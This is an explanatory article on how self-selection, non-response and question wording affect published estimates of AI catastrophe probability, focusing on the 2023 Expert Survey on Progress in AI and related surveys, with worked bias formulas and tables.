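# Self-selection and response bias among people who report high probabilities of AI catastrophe

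## What does it mean for estimates of AI catastrophe to be self-selected?

An estimate of AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control or potential. Researchers collect these estimates through surveys and forecasting tournaments, and scientists, executives and writers state their own in interviews and essays. Other people quote the numbers as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

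Estimates of AI catastrophe are self-selected when people's opinions about the risk influence whether they end up giving an estimate. Each published estimate comes from someone who made choices that others did not, such as taking a job in AI, answering a survey email, or writing down a percentage. If people who expect catastrophe make these choices more often than people who don't, the average published estimate will be higher than the average opinion in the wider group, and if they make them less often, it will be lower.

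The same effect appears in surveys unrelated to AI. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a review of American survey methods, gives the example of volunteering. People who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, so volunteers probably made up a growing share of samples as response rates fell. This gap also exists within each demographic group, so the usual correction of giving more weight to under-represented ages or regions does not remove the bias. Worry about AI might also be linked to willingness to answer surveys, but it is hard to find out whether it is.

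The probability matters because it feeds directly into judgements about which problems deserve people's time and money. Scale, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem (80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice). For AI catastrophe this comes to roughly

scale ≈ probability of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy

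so a probability five times too high makes the problem look five times bigger than it is. The error does not fade further along, either. In 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, scale multiplies with neglectedness and solvability, and the value of one more person's work rises or falls in proportion to each of the three. 80,000 Hours scores scale from 0 to 16, with two points for each factor of ten, and on that scoring a fivefold error comes to about 1.4 points. That is enough to reorder problems that score close together and too little to move one that leads by a wide margin.

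Errors of that size are easy to imagine, because groups formed in different ways give very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which went to researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject specialists debated superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard lecture. The remaining row in the table comes from a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders.

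| Group | How its members came to be counted | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Received an invitation and answered it, as 15% did | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Attended a summit on existential risk, answered, and agreed to share their answers (59 people) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
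| Superforecasters, 2022 | Joined a tournament lasting months (88 people) | Human extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard lecture audience, March 2026 | Came to a talk on a book about AI extinction and filled in polls before and after it (89 people) | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, no date | 40–60% band, before the talk |

The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Selection can't be assumed to explain that whole gap, because the four groups answered different questions. The superforecasters' figure covers only extinction, and a question about a broader event would have produced a higher one. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so a pandemic or a nuclear war counts towards their 25%. The lecture audience had to assume that nobody outside the companies would intervene, which removes one of the main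 ways the world might avoid the outcome. Neither their question nor the AI authors' had an end date. The oldest and newest figures are also more than three years apart. Selection could still explain much of the difference between the groups, but the table doesn't measure its effect.

### Three points of selection

People's opinions about AI can first affect who gets counted when they choose a field. A person who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of ending humanity has a far stronger reason to switch careers and work on preventing it than a person who puts the chance at one in ten thousand. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to AI researchers in general. They argue that a main motive for becoming an AI researcher is the belief that AI can change the world, and that someone who already thinks the technology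 is that powerful will find it natural to think it might do terrible harm. They give no measurements of this effect. Career choice can also lower estimates. People who fear AI may refuse to help build it, which would leave AI laboratories with the less worried, and Kestin and Soares mention career selection as something that could pull AI researchers' estimates down.

A person's estimate may also change after they enter the field, because of what they read or whom they work with. This learning effect produces the same high average as selection, and researchers cannot separate the two with a single survey.

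People also select themselves when they decide whether to answer a survey. A researcher who worries about extinction may be willing to spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire about the future of AI, while a colleague who thinks the subject is silly deletes the invitation. The opposite can happen if the worried researcher is busy and the sceptic wants to register disagreement. When people who don't answer differ in opinion from those who do, the resulting error is called non-response bias. It can affect individual questions too, since some people stop halfway and others skip questions they find absurd.

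Selection also occurs when people decide whether to publish an estimate. There is no list of people invited to publish one, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Most people who consider the risk negligible never decide whether they mean 0.1% or 0.001%, and they would have little reason to publish the number if they did. However, academics who fear ridicule may keep a high estimate private, as may employees whose company would dislike the publicity. This selection also affects the 25% figure for safety leaders in the table, which covers only those who agreed to make their answers public.

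All three points concern who ends up in the sample. Response bias is a separate error, in which the question or the setting moves people's answers away from what they believe. If every member of the group replied, non-response bias would disappear, but a leading question would still distort the answers. Kestin and Soares list the errors separately for their own poll: attendees chose a lecture with a provocative title, only some of the roughly 180 people present filled in the forms, and those who answered after hearing the case for danger may have felt social pressure to give a high number. Grace and colleagues write "response bias" when they check whether participants differ from non-participants, which is non-response bias under the definitions given here.

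### How far selection can move a figure

Non-response bias has an exact expression, which Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive in a few lines. Take a group of N people. R of them would answer the survey and M would not, so N = R + M. Write Yr for the average estimate among those who answer and Ym for the average among those who don't. The average for the whole group is

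Y = (R/N) × Yr + (M/N) × Ym

Subtract this from Yr, which is the figure that the survey team can publish. Since R/N equals 1 − M/N, most of the respondents' part cancels and leaves

Yr − Y = (M/N) × (Yr − Ym)

M/N is the share who don't answer, so in words:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

Nonresponse biases a survey average by the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents. Groves and Couper illustrate this with invented figures for household spending on clothes. If 95% of people respond and non-respondents spend $300 more than respondents, the survey average is only $15 too low. If 60% respond and the gap is $27, it is $10.80 too low. But if 60% respond and the gap is $300, it is $120 too low, more than a third of the true average. This calculation crudely assumes that each person either always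 or never responds. Giving each person some probability of responding is more realistic, but Groves and Couper consider the difference minor for the bias of an average.

In practice the survey team knows the response rate and does not know Ym, because the people who could supply it are the ones who didn't reply. So it helps to have a formula that starts from the data in hand and asks how lopsided the answering would have to be. Draw a line at some probability, say 10%, and call estimates above it high and the rest low. Let t be the true share of high estimates in the group. Suppose people with low estimates answer with probability r and people with high estimates are k times likelier to answer, with probability kr. The number k is the selection ratio. Among those who reply, the share with high estimates is

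s = tkr / (tkr + (1 − t)r)

The r cancels from top and bottom. Solving what is left for t gives

t = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The true share equals the observed share, s, when k = 1, is smaller when k is above 1, and is larger when k is below 1. The same identity appears in different notation in *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators* (2010), a statistics paper on estimating how common an infection is when infected and uninfected people respond at different rates.

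The observed odds of a high estimate, meaning the share of people with high estimates divided by the share without, are k times the true odds. The ratios at the three points of selection multiply. If worried people are twice as likely to enter a field, twice as likely to answer a survey once there, and half as likely to let anyone publish their answer, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. Two modest selection effects in the same direction therefore produce a large one, while opposite effects can cancel, so that the published figure shows no sign of either.

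This hypothetical example uses both formulas. A survey team invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% and 800 put it at 2%. The average estimate among all 1,000 is therefore 7.6%. The table shows four possible patterns of response.

| Who answers | Response rate | High estimates among replies | Average reply | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 high, 80 low (k = 3) | 14% | 43% | 14.0% | +6.4 points |
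| 28 high, 112 low (k = 1) | 14% | 20% | 7.6% | none |
| 14 high, 126 low (k ≈ 0.44) | 14% | 10% | 4.8% | −2.8 points |
| 180 high, 420 low (k ≈ 1.7) | 60% | 30% | 10.4% | +2.8 points |

In the top row, the 860 people who don't reply include 140 with high estimates and 720 with low ones, and their average estimate is about 6.6%. The first formula gives 0.86 × (14.0 − 6.6), or about 6.4 points, which is the difference between the average among those who reply (14.0%) and the average for the whole group (7.6%). The second formula recovers the true share of people with high estimates from their share of the replies: 0.43 / (0.43 + 3 × 0.57) = 0.20.

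Of the three rows with a 14% response rate, one has a large upward bias, one has no bias, and one has a downward bias. The row with a 60% response rate has a larger bias than one of these three. A high response rate limits how large k can be. If 950 of the 1,000 had replied, then even with all 200 worried researchers among them, 750 of the other 800 must have replied too, so k could not exceed about 1.07. With only 140 replies, k has no upper limit, because all of them could have come from the 200 worried researchers. A low response rate therefore allows a large bias, but it doesn't show whether there is one or which direction it runs.

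Evidence from ordinary surveys suggests that a low response rate does not by itself make results biased. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and measures of bias. In one comparison, a quick American poll with a 25% response rate and a slower, more rigorous one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. But a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census, which 96.5% answered. Bias arises when the thing being studied affects whether people answer, as poor health can. The 15% response rate in the 2023 survey of AI authors does not show whether fear of AI catastrophe influences AI researchers' decisions to respond.

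Most headlines about AI risk quote a median, which selection can leave unchanged or shift suddenly. In the invented group, the median reply is 2% in every row of the table, even where the average is badly wrong, because high estimates never make up half the replies. If k were 5, they would make up 56%, and the median would jump from 2% to 30%. Real opinions are spread more smoothly, but the second formula still applies, with the line drawn at the median. Half the replies lie above it, so s = 0.5 and the true share above it is 1 / (1 + k). If people with estimates above a published median of 5% had been three times as likely to answer as the rest, only a quarter of the whole group would really be above 5%. The group's own median would then be lower, by an amount that depends on how the low estimates are distributed.

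### Representing a group and being right

The word "true" in these formulas refers to what a group of people actually think, whether or not they are correct. The two questions are easy to confuse, and an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum under the heading *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* has a useful parallel. Surveys of philosophers find that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists. Citing this to show that most philosophers are theists would be misleading, presumably because believers are more likely to take up the subject. But this selection does not show that the specialists are wrong about God. They may have been believers before they read any of the arguments, and they may also know the arguments better than anyone else does.

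A sample can be biased only with respect to some group that a reader has in mind. If the question is what AI safety leaders think, selection into the field does not bias the February 2026 figure, because the people who entered are the people of interest. The figure may still be biased by who answered and who agreed to publication. Selection into the field becomes a problem when someone offers 25% as the view of informed people generally. That group has no clear boundary. Authors of machine learning papers, professional forecasters and safety researchers could all reasonably be called informed, and each group was selected in a different way.

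Narayanan and Kapoor give selection as the leading reason why forecasters might systematically overestimate the risk. Selection into a field can explain why its members' average estimate is higher than a wider group's, but it makes their average higher than the actual risk only if the wider group's estimate was about right or too high. If outsiders underestimate the danger because they have never looked into it, a self-selected group could be a biased sample and still be closer to the truth. Selection does weaken the evidence that agreement within the group would otherwise provide. Agreement among specialists who started out doubtful would be much stronger evidence than agreement among specialists who entered the field with high estimates, and their survey answers don't show which of these describes them.

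Among XPT participants, track records on short-run questions do not help settle who is right about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known with their beliefs about long-run risk, and found close to no correlation.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why even a much longer record might not help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To have a 95% chance of detecting from their scores that the first forecaster is better, one would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the Brier score, the two common ways of grading probabilities. The example is artificial,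 but ordinary events almost never test how well a person handles small probabilities, so the same problem arises in judging whether 0.38% or 5% is closer to the truth.

Grace and colleagues similarly treat the AI researchers' predictions in their own survey as one piece of evidence, and warn against taking them as a reliable guide to objective truth. Even a perfect correction for selection would only show more accurately what AI researchers think. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from their views requires a separate argument about whose judgement deserves weight. The following sections therefore separate the question of what researchers believe from the question of how likely catastrophe is.

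## Are researchers who fear AI catastrophe likelier to answer surveys?

Researchers who fear AI catastrophe are probably somewhat likelier to answer surveys, though nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI. Its organisers invited a defined list of researchers, so they could compare the employers and publication records of those who replied with those of people who didn't. It is very unlikely that the results came mainly from researchers who were already strongly worried about AI. A milder bias remains possible, and it would not have to be large to change the most quoted figure, a median of 5%.

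### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

AI Impacts, the research group behind ESPAI, tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses.

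Much of the survey was designed to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, or could send the equivalent to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. Money gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with AI, so it should bring the selection ratio, k, closer to 1.

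Grace and colleagues tested the payment on two pilot groups, each containing 5% of the addresses, and offered money to only one. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. The paper does not report the two response rates or whether the groups' estimates of catastrophe differed. Comparing those estimates would have been a direct test of selection, because if the $50 brought in less worried people who would otherwise have deleted the email, the paid group's estimates should have been lower.

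Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

Every respondent had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Each person also got one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with median answers of 5%, 10% and 5%.

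AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, which would provide a check on the 2023 results, but the 2024 results do not seem to have been published. When AlexChalk (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for newer surveys, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied on 30 July that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, still lists them as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are therefore the latest full set, and they describe opinion three years ago.

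### Who did not answer

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. They searched public sources for each person's gender, region, PhD start year, number of citations, and sector (industry or academia). They also checked whether respondents' estimates differed by these characteristics. Four groups were under-represented.

| Group | How often its members answered | What those who answered thought | Likely effect of the shortage on published estimates |
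|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5%, the same as academics | None visible |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad | Slightly upwards |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the base rate | 59.0% gave at least 5%, against 57.8% of all respondents | Close to none |
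| People in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the base rate | Median of 10% on the extinction questions among those who took a first degree in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America | Downwards |

People in Asia were underrepresented among respondents, but more replies from them would probably have raised the estimates, so their absence doesn't support the usual suspicion that the estimates are too high. Women were also underrepresented, and more replies from them would probably have lowered the estimates, but there are too few women in the field for this to matter much. If 10% of the non-respondents are women, then about 6.6% of the respondents are, and weighting women properly would shift about three percentage points of the sample from men to women.

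Time in the field might matter more. Among 2023 respondents, 54.4% of those with at least five years in their current field gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.0% of those with at least 20 years. If veterans ignore the invitation more often than newcomers, the published figures are a little too high. The 2016 round of ESPAI, which had a 21% response rate, provides some evidence that veterans do. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) compare 406 respondents from that round with 399 non-respondents. (The response rate is based on 352 replies, and they do not explain the mismatch.) The respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field and the non-respondents 11.1. Non-respondents also had more citations, 4,528 on average against 2,741. For 2023, Grace and colleagues collected PhD start years but do not report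 how far the two groups differed on them.

These comparisons can detect only selection related to traits that appear on a CV. They assume that industry researchers who didn't answer hold the same opinions as those who did, which is the assumption in doubt. If a professor who is frightened of AI replies and a colleague of the same age at the same university doesn't because the subject bores them, a demographic comparison won't detect the difference.

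### The case against the survey

Some researchers declined to answer because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required him to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts.

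Some critics do answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in the survey and his answers are in the data, but he later regretted taking part because he thought the extinction questions invited baseless speculation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Nonresponse like hers lowers the response rate without necessarily biasing the results, whereas nonresponse like Dietterich's also biases them. Mitchell suspects that surveys like this one attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". The second group would bias the results if worried people are keener.

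Recipients could guess from the organisers' connections what the survey would ask about. AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. The invitation named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of the survey. Someone who recognised the names might answer because they share the movement's concern about AI, or delete the email because they don't, and either reaction would raise k.

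AI Impacts replies that different logos made no systematic difference. In 2022 Grace sent small batches of invitations under various combinations of names: Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation known for its warnings about AI), and none at all. All the combinations drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Grace acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email. Similar response rates don't rule out bias either, because a well-known logo could attract some worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics, raising the average answer without changing the response rate.

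Other critics object to the 15% response rate itself. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the results for the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, and a user called lilly argued in the comments that a rate this low on a loaded subject makes it impossible to rule out serious bias. The commenter pointed out that several medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below about 60%. AI Impacts answers that 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. It cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was nearer 10%.

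Neither point is strong evidence about bias. A 15% response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one, and response rates predicted bias poorly in the 59 studies whose results the National Research Council cites.

To keep its 2022 questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions. Of the 4,271 people contacted, 149 answered one version of the extinction question, 162 answered a second version, and 559 answered the general question about extremely bad outcomes. Critics complained that only about 3% of those contacted gave a probability of extinction, but that figure counts only the first version and overlooks the random assignment. A random subset of respondents is no more biased than the full set, though its smaller size adds noise. With 149 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points on a share near one half. In 2023,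 97% of respondents answered the general question and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions.

### What AI Impacts can and cannot rule out

People who dislike the extinction questions could also distort the results by quitting partway, though this could hardly have affected the 2023 medians. AI Impacts considered a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

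AI Impacts also argues that the low drop-out rate is evidence against many people refusing the survey because they expected questions about extinction, since more people would then have quit on reaching those questions. This is suggestive at best. Someone who has already spent ten minutes and has $50 coming has good reasons to carry on, however silly the next question seems, and people who feel strongly enough to refuse will mostly have left before then.

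AI Impacts' best argument deals with AI safety researchers who have heard of the survey and are glad to take part. Grace accepts that they are probably over-represented, and a handful of people have emailed her to check that their safety-minded colleagues were invited. So AI Impacts looks only at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. Their median is also 5%. People who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it.

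A calculation from the published figures supports the same conclusion. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given these impacts "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too.

Removing the keenest respondents does not correct for the people who never opened the survey, though. A researcher who deletes an email about the future of AI because they think the topic is science fiction is missing from both the full sample and the group that had thought little about it. The check also does not account for people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject a good deal and reject the organisers' framing.

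There is very little evidence on how many researchers ignore surveys because they object to the research. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let non-respondents explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands of invitations. Two of the 12 said they were partly trying to prevent what they thought the research would lead to, either advocacy for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace suggests on this basis that such motives could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but doubts the share is that high and thinks the effect would be small in any case.

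Her view of the effect is right for 10%, but not by a wide margin. Suppose that 10% of the 15,681 people who didn't answer are objectors who would all put the chance below 5%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The share of all invited researchers at 5% or more would drop from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median wouldn't change. If objectors made up 16% of non-respondents, or about one in six, the share would fall to 50%, and any more objectors would lower the median. Two out of 12 is also one in six, but a sample of 12 is too small to show whether the median would hold.

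### How much selection it takes to move the figures

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, the true share would be about 20%. The selection formula gives 18% for that ratio (k = 3), 25% for k = 2, and 31% for k = 1.5.

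Christiano finds a ratio of 3 implausibly large and would be surprised even by 2. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, and he sees no obvious reason why a view about extinction would hugely influence whether someone opens it. He also appeals to the piranha problem. Dozens of things affect whether a busy person answers an email, including workload, seniority, money and mood, and they cannot all have large, independent effects because the total variation in answering is limited. A loosely related opinion is therefore unlikely to double the response rate.

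Finally, he points to the largest demographic gaps, between industry and academia or between junior and senior authors. These are ratios of about 1.5, which he takes as a sensible guess for opinion too. He thinks the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%", which is what the formula gives for a ratio of 1.5 in either direction.

This is a reasonable argument about the size of the ratio, and it is good enough to support the claim that many AI researchers take the risk seriously. At k = 1.5, nearly a third of the field would still put the chance at 10% or more. The argument is much less reassuring about the median. The following table applies the formula to the shares that Grace and colleagues published, but the calculations are not theirs.

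| Selection ratio (k) | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people answer less) | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no selection) | 57.8% | 38% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |

A ratio of about 1.4 is enough to take the median below 5%. Christiano's guess of 1.5 exceeds that, as does the measured gap between academics and industry researchers, who were 61% as common among respondents (a ratio of about 1.6). Conversely, the median would reach 10% if people who gave at least 10% were about 40% less likely to answer than the rest.

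The ratio at the 5% line is probably smaller than the ratio between real enthusiasts and real sceptics. The line separates someone who would say 5% from someone who would say 3%, and that difference seems unlikely to have much to do with who opens an email. Most respondents had not thought hard about the question, and many presumably picked a number on the spot, after agreeing to take part. People with strong feelings are far from the line on either side. For the ratio to reach 1.4 at 5%, they would have to be numerous enough to outweigh a large, indifferent middle.

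Another test is to include the 492 people who opened the survey without answering. If all of them would have said less than 5%, the share at 5% or more among all 3,270 people who opened it would be about 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. That assumption is harsh, because people who hadn't answered anything could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Many of the 492 probably left before they saw the word, and some will have left for unrelated reasons. Still, 492 people could be enough to move the median below 5%, and another 15,000 or so never opened the survey.

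Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the survey shows only that between 6% and 91% of the 18,459 researchers invited would give at least 10%. The 38% of respondents who did so come to about 1,050 people. The true share is 6% if none of the non-respondents agree with them and 91% if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, and the range is this wide because 85% of those invited didn't respond. The lower end is still useful. AI Impacts says that one purpose of the survey was to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the roughly 1,050 published AI researchers who gave at least 10% are evidence against it, whatever the non-respondents think.

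Non-response also cannot have inflated the average by more than a factor of 6.6. The 15% of invited people who responded gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, so the mean for everyone invited would be about 1.4% even if every non-respondent had put the chance at zero. A fivefold error, which would lower AI risk's score by about 1.4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, would require non-respondents to average about 0.5%. A twofold error would require them to average 3.7%, which is easy to imagine.

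Christiano thinks response bias is a secondary problem. He is more bothered that typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the long-term impact of AI, so even a survey with a perfect sample would mostly collect intuitive reactions.

### Other surveys that checked their non-respondents

Müller and Bostrom made the only published attempt to press nonrespondents for answers, a decade before the 2023 survey. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 31% of about 550 people replied. They had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the groups came, so those people knew who was writing to them.

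| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability that the long-run impact of human-level AI is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | about 250 | 10% | 6% |
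| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The two groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates of catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom report an overall mean of 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to roughly 12%. The higher response rates among the more worried groups therefore inflated the combined figure by about half.

The reason for the difference in response rates is less clear. People who attend a conference on general intelligence tend to be interested in the subject and to have a personal link to the organisers, and either could make them reply. The Greek researchers also received the request through a mailing list, which is easy to ignore, because Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for them. ESPAI's organisers wrote to each researcher individually and contacted only authors at leading venues, so these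 effects should be much weaker there.

Müller and Bostrom worried about selection, mostly that people who think human-level AI is far off or a confused idea might not respond. Their invitation to the most cited authors asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, told them he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire".

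Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average, and the philosopher's dates fell between the group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expect AI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The comparison covered only when human-level AI would arrive, so it provides no evidence about whether non-respondents worry less about catastrophe. The other 25 never responded, so the people least willing to answer are still missing.

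In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They contacted 2,652 people in late 2019 and received 524 responses (20%). Respondents worked in academia more often than non-respondents and had lower h-indexes (a measure that combines how much a researcher publishes with how often others cite that work). The 2016 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI had the same pattern, so these surveys seem to regularly underrepresent busy, senior and commercially employed researchers. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of worrying levels of bias.

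Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, against 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after. All three surveys covered authors at the same two conferences, with similar response rates and nearly the same list of outcomes. Selection could explain the gap if the two teams' invitations appealed to different people, but there are many other possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition of human-level AI. Many of their respondents also skipped questions: 214 of the 524 gave no forecast of when such machines would arrive, and 373 people answered the question about long-run impact, including some recontacted from the 2016 survey. Whatever the cause, a shift from 5% to 2% is about what one would expect, because a small change in the sample can move the median off a popular round number.

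### Measuring the ratio directly

Every check so far has been indirect, either comparing CVs or discarding the keenest respondents. A direct measurement would need answers from people who normally refuse. lilly suggested writing to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100, in the hope of a much higher response rate. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". In the FAQ, she nevertheless says AI Impacts could still try a similar idea, paying some respondents much more than $50 to see what changes.

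Even a small rise in the response rate would be informative. If a larger payment raised it by ten percentage points, and the new respondents' estimates matched those of the people who answered for $50, selection by opinion would look weak. If the new respondents' estimates were clearly lower, the size of the difference would give a first measurement of k.

In an earlier forum thread about the 2022 results, *how bad a future do ml researchers expect*, one reader asked whether researchers who are more concerned about the risk are also likelier to complete the survey. Another replied, "I'd guess very slightly, yes", but knew of no easy way to get much evidence. The same person made the most ambitious proposal, which was to add a couple of questions to the form people fill in to attend a big AI conference. Nearly everyone who wanted to attend would answer, worried or not, so their opinions would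 have very little effect on who responded. The writer thought this was probably impossible for anyone who was not "incredibly well-connected".

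## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Small changes in wording move AI researchers' answers about as much as plausible non-response bias would. Changing the definition of a catastrophe has a larger effect, and one change of format cut the public's estimates by a factor of about 600,000. The team that found this had not tested the format on experts by September 2024, so its effect on AI researchers' 5% median is uncertain. All these effects would remain even if every invited researcher replied.

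### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways in the 2023 ESPAI. Every respondent got a general question about five long-run outcomes and one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the groups given different extinction questions alike on average, so selection can't explain why their answers differ.

The shares in the table come from Grace and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those shares with the selection formula, gives the selection ratio (k) that would raise the general question's 38% to the share in that row.

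| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five, assuming machines outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 38% | 1 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% | 1.1 |
| The same, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% | 1.4 |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% | 1.7 |

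The largest difference in the table is equivalent to a selection ratio of 1.7, slightly more than the 1.5 that Paul Christiano guessed for non-response. The means differ more. The mean was 9% on the general question, and Kestin and Soares give 16.2% for the question about AI advances with no time limit. The second mean is 1.8 times as high, even though the people who answered that question were a random half of those who answered the general one. This difference adds about half a point to the scale score that 80,000 Hours uses.

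If anything, the general question should have produced higher answers, because it assumes that human-level machines exist and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. Its answers were probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas a person asked only about extinction can write 20% without deciding how to divide the other 80%. Both formats affect the answers, and it isn't clear which better measures what people believe.

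The median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median for the question about AI advances causing extinction. Yet extinction caused by human inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong may make the outcome easier to imagine. But 51% of respondents gave at least the higher median on the loss-of-control question, against 47% on the broader one, and that four-point gap could be chance with samples of this size. The median doubled because those two shares fall on either side of half.

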